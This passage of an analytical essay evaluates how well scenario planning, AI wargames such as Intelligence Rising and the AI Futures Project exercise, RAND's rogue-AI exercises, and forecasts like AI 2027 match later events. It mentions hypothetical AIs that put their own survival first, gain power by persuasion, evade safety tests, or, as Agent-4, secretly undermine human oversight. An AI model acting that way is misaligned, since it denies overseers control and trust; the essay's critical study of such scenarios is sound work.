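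Wack's team refused to give its scenarios probabilities, but it plainly thought a future that needed three miracles was unlikely. This was effectively a forecast, and a good one. The team identified the pressure on prices but not the trigger, the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 and the embargo that followed.

Accounts differ on what Shell did with the warning. In the popular version, the company was ready for the crisis and overtook its rivals. Wack's own account is more modest. He admitted that the early scenarios interested many managers without changing what they did, but he credited the scenarios with helping Shell react faster once the crisis had begun, for example by cutting back its plans for new refineries. The *MIT Sloan Management Review* article that Paul Schoemaker co-wrote says that the company ignored the early scenarios.

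Most of the evidence for the story comes from insiders such as Wack and Schoemaker, who both worked in Shell's planning department. An outsider could check it against the company's accounts. If the scenarios changed decisions, Shell should have started cutting its refinery plans between the 1972 presentation and October 1973, while its competitors were still expanding. If it cut them only afterwards, and no faster than its competitors, Shell had real foresight but gained little from it.

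### Scoring a whole collection

Measuring how often scenario planners or wargamers are right would require a complete collection of their work, scored item by item. One success at Shell can't show this, and neither can Sigma. The closest thing is probably an evaluation of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list and reported in 2002 that fewer than half of the forecasts were both good and timely, though the figure was about 80% in computing and communications.

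If "very likely" meant 80% and exactly half of the innovations had arrived, the list's Brier score would be 0.68 on the original scale, worse than the 0.50 from assigning every innovation a 50% chance. Kahn and Wiener were good at identifying possible inventions but overconfident about how many would arrive. But these were separate predictions about technology, with no causal story connecting them, so the result is weak evidence about full scenarios.

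Sets of scenarios are harder to score because the scenarios in a set often start out alike. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared real-world data with four scenarios based on the model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population, industry and resources. The data best fitted two of them, one in which growth ends in collapse and one in which new technology limits the damage to a milder decline. The curves of these two scenarios had barely begun to separate, so half a century of data could not yet show which one the world was following.

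## What tabletop exercises about AI have shown

Researchers, think tanks and AI companies have run many exercises in which people play governments, AI developers and sometimes the AI itself. Much of what happens in these games is set in the future, so nobody can fully check it against real events yet. The exercises have still produced several good discoveries of moves or gaps that planners had overlooked. They may also train the players, but the evidence for this is thin. Their endings are weak evidence about the future because the rules made many of those endings likely.

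### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, the exercise about an AI race, grew out of a three-person role-play at Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a project page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In the early games players chose their own roles and could try anything, so the results depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", as *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* acknowledges. One of these games ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1% and reports that someone had built AGI. Despite its precision, the unemployment figure depended on the facilitator's decisions about how technology advanced and what the players' actions achieved.

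In 2019 the designers added structure to the game. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, for instance the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, and a number of AI researchers, called "talent". In each turn, which usually represents two years, a team takes any two policy actions and assigns its talent to research. All the teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have done, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once.

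Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which advances a team needs before it can attempt others. In the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the first level of language technology lets a team publish a general language model (one extra talent), sell a product that continues a user's text (one extra point of budget) or build automated propaganda (one extra point of soft power).

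In an invented example of a turn, Alphabet assigns three researchers to language technology and rolls a die for each. A 5 or 6 is a success, and the dice show 2, 3 and 5, so Alphabet gets its model. Each team takes two actions, at least one of which must be public. The American team publicly proposes a treaty on safety testing and secretly spies on Tencent. China's team, which discussed the treaty with the Americans beforehand, publicly supports it. It also secretly sends hackers to steal Alphabet's language research, without knowing whether there will be anything to steal.

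Suppose the facilitator gives the hackers two dice and they need only one success. Their chance is 1 − (4/6)², or about 56%, compared with 33% for one die and 80% for four. They roll a 6 and a 1, so the theft works. The facilitator still has to decide what China learns from the stolen research, whether Alphabet notices and whether the treaty survives, so the game combines dice with considerable free adjudication.

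A team can win by safely developing a transformative AI technology or by getting one of its scores three points above the next highest and holding that lead for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds transformative AI without enough safety work.

### What three facilitators remember

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A specialist in eliciting expert judgement questioned the game's three senior facilitators about recurring storylines and how their own views had changed. The facilitators had record forms for only 17 games, so they relied on memory for the other 26.

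The facilitators identified twelve recurring patterns. Teams raced to develop AI, spied on one another and formed blocs along national lines. They made international agreements, but these often came under strain, and unexpected crises changed the course of play. The facilitators concluded that AI races are destabilising and that countries need to cooperate to avoid catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the main weaknesses. The same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. A facilitator who expects a race may make rulings that reward racing and later remember the races better than the quiet games. An outsider could partly check for this bias by reading the 17 forms, without seeing the list of patterns, and counting what happened in each game.

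The players also came from linked networks, so many had probably read the same arguments about AI. This makes the 43 games less informative than they seem. If any two games have a correlation of ρ in whether a pattern appears, n games tell an analyst as much about how common the pattern is as this number of independent games:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the correlation between the games' results were 0.2, the 43 games would provide only as much information as fewer than five independent games (43 / 9.4). Nobody has measured the real correlation, but shared facilitators and networks would tend to raise it.

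### Patterns that the rules made likely

The study links each pattern to the game mechanics behind it. This is helpful, because some of the patterns would have been hard to avoid. The following table sets some of them against the published rules and suggests changes that would test how much the rules matter:

| Pattern | What favours it in the game | A change that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
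| Races | A team can win by getting three points ahead | Score each team on its own prosperity, whatever the others have |
| Espionage | Cyber power is one of four scores, and the briefing suggests hacking other players | Remove the score and the suggestion |
| National blocs | Each company comes from one of the two states | Add companies from other countries |
| Broken agreements | A team can keep one of its two actions secret | Make every action public in half of the games |
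| Unexpected crises | The rules generate random events | Leave the events out |

The designers added victory conditions some years into the project, so these may not have applied in all 43 games. In games with those conditions, racing is roughly what a sensible player would choose.

The facilitators' observation that teams formed national blocs also needs a baseline. Four teams can split into two pairs in three ways, one of which puts each company with its own government. Random pairing would produce national blocs a third of the time, so the observation is informative only if blocs formed much more often than that.

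Espionage is a little more informative. It also came up in the early free-form games, before cyber power was a score, so the score can't be the only cause. The agreements may be the most interesting pattern, because players wanted treaties even though the briefing offers no points for signing one, perhaps because they would all lose if global stability collapsed.

The arrival of transformative AI isn't a finding at all. According to CSER, the free-form games typically continued until it appeared.

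Journalists have sometimes treated the game as confirmation. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), for example, said the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will lead to reckless use of unsafe technology. The game can't validate this because its rules reward getting ahead. The results would have been much stronger evidence either way if players had kept racing when the rules gave them no reason to, or had refused to race despite the rewards.

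### Whether the players learn anything

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly an educational game, so it may be fairer to judge it by what it teaches. CSER lists the game's first purpose as making radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy staff and students, and its second as teaching lessons from AI governance research.

A game can make players more concerned about AI without teaching them anything true. Just imagining an event can make people think it more likely, and spending four hours in a world with transformative AI may well have that effect on players. Their greater concern would be an improvement if they had been dismissing a real danger, but it doesn't show that they had been.

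The organisers survey players before and after each exercise, observe them during play and ask facilitators for assessments. CSER promised on its page that publications based on this data would appear "shortly". The 2025 journal version of the 43-game study still described the evaluation of participants as forthcoming, and no results seem to have appeared since. The available evidence is an early impression that most players were satisfied and wanted to play again, which does not show that they learned anything.

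Successive groups of AI doctoral students have played Intelligence Rising, and such groups would be well suited to a trial of the game's effects. The organisers could randomly assign half of a group to play in the first week and half in the third, and test everyone in the second. The test should include questions with known answers, such as which government body controls chip exports, and a new policy problem for independent judges to mark. Without a comparison group, surveys before and after the game can't separate its effect from the effect of spending an afternoon talking about AI policy.

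### When somebody plays the AI

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs an exercise in which one person plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players. One played the American president, another a chief of staff, and another the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*.

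Adler played the AI and rolled dice at the start to determine its values. The rolls gave him an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. In another game, the AI player drew goals from a distribution that included aligned and misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

Drawing the AI's goals at random is a sensible way to handle a question that nobody can answer yet, and it stops the AI player from choosing to play a villain. But the designers still decide how often the AI is dangerous. If four faces of a six-sided die produce a misaligned AI, about two-thirds of games will start with one. The speed of AI progress is also an input, so the exercise can't provide evidence about how likely misalignment is or how fast AI will progress.

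Adler also points out that a human can't plan like a superintelligence. The person playing the AI may lose because they ran out of ideas, or win because the facilitator was generous about what a cleverer plan could achieve. One participant wished the game could respond accurately to creative strategies, instead of depending on a game master's rushed decisions. Another played a game in which the AI gained power by persuading people, but wasn't sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive.

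That second participant had played two versions of the exercise. In the first, the US government was much more cautious and competent than the participant expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the people won easily. In the second, China was the cautious and competent power and wanted to avoid both an AI catastrophe and American dominance, but the AIs won easily.

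The participant thought the difference came from bargaining power. When the United States proposes a pause, it gives up a race it would probably win, so China is happy to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. When China proposes one, it has little to offer an American government that isn't worried. In the game, China couldn't even get Brazil's support, because Brazil was afraid to oppose the United States. China also had little time, since the game started about nine months before superintelligence.

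A contrast between two games is weak statistical evidence. If people won half of all games regardless of which country was cautious, the chance of a human victory in the first game and an AI victory in the second would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. There is also a rival explanation, since at least one other person involved thought China could have played more boldly.

Four games of each version would be much better. If these eight games produced four human victories and four AI victories, only two of the 70 ways to divide them between the versions would give one version all the human victories, so such a split would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The organisers should also use the same AI goals in matched pairs of games, much as Epstein kept the die rolls fixed when comparing adjudicators.

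Even a perfect split would only show how the exercise behaves. The pause in the first version succeeded partly because the designers gave the United States a government that wanted one. The argument about bargaining power is more valuable than the result because analysts can examine it without the game. They can compare American and Chinese computing power, ask what China could offer or threaten, and look at how countries like Brazil have acted when the two disagreed.

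### Moves and gaps that planners had missed

Planners can check some of a game's findings without trusting the game itself. In the game with the cautious China, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan, the maker of most advanced chips, even more important. Suppose Taiwan's monthly output adds 3% to the world's AI computing power. If an attack destroys 80% of the existing stock, the same output adds 15% to what is left. Military planners can repeat this calculation with real figures.

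The same game included a power struggle inside an American AI company, in which it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. The company's safety tests had also missed the AI's tendency to seek power, because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour that this AI would have avoided. A real company can check now who is able to change its system prompts and whether its tests would detect subtler attempts to gain power.

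People outside AI policy have adapted the exercise for their own purposes. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw for a four-round game set in 2029. They played governments, AI companies, farming companies, campaigners and funders. In the game, China promoted an AI-run system for chicken farms at home and in Africa, and the campaigners organised mass protests against it. The protests achieved little because people cared more about cheap and reliable food as the risk of war grew.

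In the game, vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, but when the developers announced AGI, the employees became replaceable and lost their jobs. Campaigners can consider using sympathetic employees' influence while those employees still have it. The US government in the game also revoked or froze the tax-exempt status of some animal groups, and campaigners can work out how many of their organisations would survive such a decision.

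The organisers also noticed that every run ended with the United States and China moving towards war. They had adapted all these games from the AI Futures Project's exercise, so the repeated ending isn't independent support for that forecast. They said they didn't intend the outcomes as predictions, and that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals instead of the AI race.

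RAND has designed its exercises mainly to find gaps in government preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

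RAND's first takeaway is that the government needs to be able to identify an attacker quickly. The scenario made this conclusion almost inevitable, since its first turn was about an attack by an unknown party. The conflict between the players' preferred responses is more interesting. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. So they looked for measures that would make sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

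The players in all four runs also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, or that it knew which ones were most at risk. They wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Officials can check whether a better list exists.

Who took part affects how much weight to give the missing capabilities. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts, who may not have known about plans or tools the government already had. One strength is that Smith and colleagues had a dedicated notetaker in each session, so they can report whether a concern came up in all four runs or in only two.

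RAND had written the events of the second turn in advance, so the players could not prevent them with their first-turn orders and never learned whether those orders would have worked. The exercise is closer to a guided discussion than to a wargame in which moves have consequences.

RAND used the same format for a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten exercises, and that their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The players in Robot Insurgency had asked for rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks. Each set of players wanted tools for the crisis they had played, so a government can't use the exercises to decide how to divide its budget between the two kinds of crisis.

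In spring 2025, the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of scenario work on AI. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls its findings preliminary but recommends immediate action on the most challenging scenarios, partly on the grounds that they are becoming more plausible. They may be, but support for that claim has to come from evidence about AI progress, not from the exercise.

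### The reported rehearsal for a public revolt

In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, the players chose to discuss how the public would react. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately "gaming out" a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The executives expected the catastrophe to be a large cyberattack that might cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

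The story became narrower and more dramatic within hours. That afternoon, the headline *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) named only OpenAI, and the article's summary described "Pentagon-style war games". Curi had mentioned the Pentagon's games only to show that this kind of planning is common.

OpenAI has confirmed much less than either headline suggests. A spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams work through a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. The statement did not mention a revolt. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's article describes red-teaming of worst cases but does not mention assigned roles, moves or an adjudicator, so the executives may have been holding planning meetings rather than wargames.

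According to Curi, the planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI after such an event, though they expect obstacles, such as the economy's heavy dependence on AI investment. A role-play could test that assumption, with former members of Congress playing the Democratic leaders and others playing the president, the companies and the investors. The players might settle on a less drastic measure, such as requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI, which already has some support from both parties.

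The companies' preparations reportedly focus on educating members of Congress in order to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. This may well help the companies make better decisions for their own benefit. The public benefits only if those laws also make another disaster less likely or less harmful, and a company that rehearses alone has little reason to test whether they would.

Many industry insiders also told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. Unlike the rehearsals, this is close to a forecast that someone could score by October 2027, but it lacks a probability and a definition of "major event". One possible definition is an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off power or banking for at least a million people for a day.

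## AI scenarios checked against later events

*AI 2027* contains dated predictions with numbers, so people could start grading it within months, unlike the insiders' expectation of a "major event". AI has mostly progressed somewhat more slowly than in the story, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster, and AI may be speeding up AI research sooner. Other graded forecasts about AI also have mixed records. These results provide little evidence about the story's later events, in which AI systems escape human control.

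### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the race to build AGI. In mid-2025, AI agents can run errands and write code, but unreliably. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By March 2027 it has "superhuman coders", which can do any programming task its best engineer can, but faster and more cheaply. AI reaches superintelligence before the end of that year. In later chapters, a model called Agent-4 secretly undermines human oversight and prepares to shape its successor.

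The writers worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They aimed for predictive accuracy and say they had no particular ending in mind. But the second ending, in which developers slow down, is harder to treat as a forecast because they added it partly to show a more hopeful outcome.

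In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that 2027 was their most likely single year for AGI when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 50% spread thinly over later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is the end of 2029.

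### How the authors graded themselves

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events moved as fast as in the story and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, the story's leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which gives a multiplier of 2.5 / 6, or about 0.42. Lifland later gave their own figure as 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

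Overall, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule, but the leading American companies were at most two months apart, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

The multiplier can also be applied to the rest of the timeline. In the story, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts for most of 2027. January 2027 is 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become about 32 (21 / 0.65), so the takeoff would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

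The 65% depends on how they averaged. Averages across categories came to between 58% and 66%, but the mean across individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Suppose those seven had a pace of 1 and the other eight, two in each of four categories, had a pace of 0.5. The average prediction would score (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5) / 15, or 73%, while the average category would score (1 + 4 × 0.5) / 5, or 60%. Averaging by category lowered the authors' score, but they preferred it because they didn't want computing power to dominate, which seems reasonable.

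One category, how much AI speeds up software research, scored only 17%, mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had believed that AI was already making research 20% faster in April 2025 and predicted 40% by December. They then learn that the true starting figure was 5%, and estimate 24% for December. The speed-up has gained 4 of the expected 20 points if measured from the old starting point, a pace of 20%, but 19 points if measured from the new one, a pace of 95%. Kokotajlo made this argument on Second Thoughts after a critic cited the 17% as evidence that the scenario was far behind. Both figures are useful, because the low one reflects the authors' error about the world in April 2025 and the high one shows that they were roughly right about the rate of change.

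A grade of 65% doesn't necessarily count against the forecasts behind the story. Lifland, one of its writers, had a median forecast of 2030 for superhuman coders, according to the AI Futures Project. The story has them arriving 23 months after publication, while mid-2030 is 63 months after it, so Lifland expected progress to average about 37% of the story's pace. Progress in 2025 was slower than in the story but faster than Lifland expected.

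### Later grades and dropped predictions

In July 2026 the authors raised their estimate to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. They thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The mid-2026 chapter did worse, since it has China's government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a priority, and neither seems to have happened.

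They had also dropped the predictions for benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025 because those predictions were old. This makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a permanent record has to keep them. One of the clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. The story has AI solving 85% of them by mid-2025, while the best real score was 74.5%.

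Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, which did not increase in the opinion survey they used to measure it. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) objected that this impression came from the people they talk to. Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should trust the chosen measure over their impressions, but suggested that they could have left the category out, because AI doesn't progress faster when the public notices it. That is right for estimating timelines, but the miss has to count when grading the scenario as a whole, because politicians' reactions to AI depend partly on what voters care about.

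### The timeline model and a surprise in November

The scenario came with a statistical model of when superhuman coders would arrive. It relied heavily on AI's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. The graph the authors first shared contained an error. In 2025, the time horizon grew at 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104% of the pace in a central run of the actual model.

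FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes a disagreement among the forecasters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the original timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders only in 2032, because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved towards that view during 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster. FutureSearch also moved its forecast, from 2032 to 2031. The end of 2025 was therefore too early to conclude that the sceptics were right.

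By August 2026 the forecasters had acknowledged that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need before a company could do without its programmers. They added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding, and all three gave similar dates. Kokotajlo saw this agreement as a reason for more confidence. But the same people had chosen the inputs to all three, and admitted they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

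Less than three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) undermined those forecasts. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which *AI 2027* reaches five months later. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

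This is the most important result in the scenario's favour so far, because the whole takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research. It is also hard to check. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the result shows the danger of stretching a timeline by a constant multiplier. Someone who relied on February's 65% would have planned for a takeoff starting around 2028, and may now have a year less to prepare.

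### What outside graders found

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that events the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. Counted from April, five months of the scenario took six months, so events moved at about 83% of the predicted pace. The grader noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) is broader, following 53 predictions. Its author, who has no connection to the scenario's writers, used AI agents to gather evidence and approved each change by hand. In April 2026 the author rated 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. These ratings support several defensible but very different summaries. The headline figure was 51%, the share of all 53 predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track. That share rises to 61% without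 the untestable predictions, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. Only 32% of the testable predictions were rated as confirmed.

Matching a story to an event also takes judgement. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws, although the company had not trained it specifically for hacking. The tracker's author matched this to Agent-2, a model from early 2027 in the story, and judged that the real model had arrived about a year early. FutureSearch matched it to a passage about Agent-1, from late 2025, which would make the real model a few months late.

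### Surveys and trend lines

If the aim is accuracy, a detailed scenario should forecast better than a survey, because it takes much more work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The starting figures include results from OpenAI's o3 model where Epoch AI gives them.

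| Measure | Start | Survey median | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
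| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey median was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change on every measure except public concern. The respondents did worse on questions that asked for probabilities. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 2, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time, though this covers only three questions.

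The scenario and the survey overlap on only three subjects. The scenario overestimated the mid-2025 score on SWE-bench Verified by 10.5 points, and the survey overestimated the December score by 7 points. The scenario did much better than the survey on revenue, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI when the actual figure was about $20 billion, although its writers probably had a few months' more data. Both overestimated public concern. These results don't show that the detailed scenario was more accurate than the survey. A proper test would have required the survey's respondents to forecast the scenario's own measures for the same dates.

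Nearly everyone has underestimated AI companies' revenue since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion a year at that point. Superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

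Many experts would have forecast better by extending a simple trend line, but only if they had picked the right trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd recalls being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but AI stayed on the faster one. Trends helped less with mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the solution holds up, that forecast would score 1.73, where 2 is the worst possible score.

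### Three older sets of predictions

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) rates three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counts eight predictions confirmed and eight falsified. The graders chose different claims from the essay, so their totals reflect those choices as well as Aschenbrenner's foresight.

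In March 2026, *How did Leo do* (2026), a grading done mostly by Anthropic's Claude, named revenue as the clearest miss in Aschenbrenner's essay. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the highest estimate available at the time of the grading was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion. That fulfils the prediction only if it was about several companies combined, but either way the graders judged it before its deadline.

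Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", dates from August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions:

| Year predicted | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is an impressive record for a story written so early, and the grader thought its overall pace was right. But the share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% to 50% to 44%, as expected when each year builds on the last. The grader also described the scoring as subjective. Some errors were in timing. The essay placed US restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that they came in late 2022. There is also a selection effect, since people remember this essay partly because it did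 well, and most scenarios from 2021 have never been graded.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids that problem by grading all its predictions the following year. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Many misses came true later. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the trade war. The forecasts don't include probabilities, so a 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how unlikely the events were. The report's staff grade their own forecasts, though they publish a reason for each verdict.

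Technology seems to have been easier to forecast than politics. The State of AI Report scored 75% on industry and 38% on geopolitics, although the geopolitics score covers only four forecasts and the report's policy forecasts did better. Dubach's list of failures includes a voluntary merger of AI companies and a coalition of democracies. *AI 2027* was wrong about China's government. This is a weakness for stories about AI risk, many of which depend on what governments do.

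### Setting game patterns beside the news

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about an AI race, reported that companies sided with their own governments and that agreements often came under strain. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic seems to offer a test of this. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and in February 2026 the defence secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. One federal court ruled against the Pentagon, but The Next Web reports that an appeals court upheld a parallel designation ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", October 2026). According to FutureSearch, OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused.

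A supporter of the game could count the broken contract as an agreement under strain and OpenAI's deal as a national bloc, while a critic could count Anthropic's refusal as evidence against national blocs. The patterns have no dates, so a missing event can always come later, and no probabilities, so nobody can say how surprising a counterexample should be. They also lack definitions, so a grader has to decide, for example, whether a Chinese company that trains its model on the outputs of an American one is committing espionage. Companies were already racing to build AI when the facilitators started counting in 2020, so the fact that they are racing in 2026 is hardly a successful prediction.

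The facilitators could still turn a pattern into a forecast, such as "There is a 70% chance that on 31 December 2027 the Pentagon will have active contracts with each of the three highest-revenue American AI companies." The forecast would score 0.18 if true and 0.98 if false.

FutureSearch compared the same dispute with a passage in *AI 2027* about May 2027, in which OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers". The theme is similar, but in the dispute a government excluded a whole company, so a strict grader would wait until May 2027 to score the prediction.

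### Early accuracy and later claims

*AI 2027*'s predictions about benchmarks and revenue are the easiest to grade, but they provide little evidence about whether the scenario or its critics are right. The critic on Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and people who expect slower, messier change make similar predictions until AGI is close. Lifland replied that some evidence will distinguish the two views earlier, though it will need careful interpretation. Both points seem right, and Bayes' rule explains how they are compatible.

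METR's finding is stronger evidence for the story's rapid takeoff than the success of the early benchmark and revenue predictions. Invented percentages can illustrate the difference. Suppose a reader gives the takeoff a 10% chance, and the early predictions had a 60% chance of coming roughly true if a takeoff is coming and 50% if it isn't. Their success should raise the reader's estimate only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or about 12%. If an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 by late 2026 had a 30% chance with a takeoff coming and 5% without, it alone would raise the estimate from 10% to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), or 40%.

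Even the METR result is almost no evidence about what goals AI systems will have. An AI that triples the speed of research might follow instructions or might undermine its overseers as Agent-4 does. That evidence has to come from tests of how AI systems behave, especially when they think nobody is watching. A forecaster who is right about revenue has shown skill at forecasting it, and perhaps good general judgement, but has not yet made a forecast about takeover that can be graded.

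### Rules for fair grading

The cases above suggest some rules for anyone who publishes an AI scenario:

- List every gradable prediction on the day of publication, with a date, a data source and a probability. Otherwise graders will choose their own lists, as they did with Aschenbrenner's essay.
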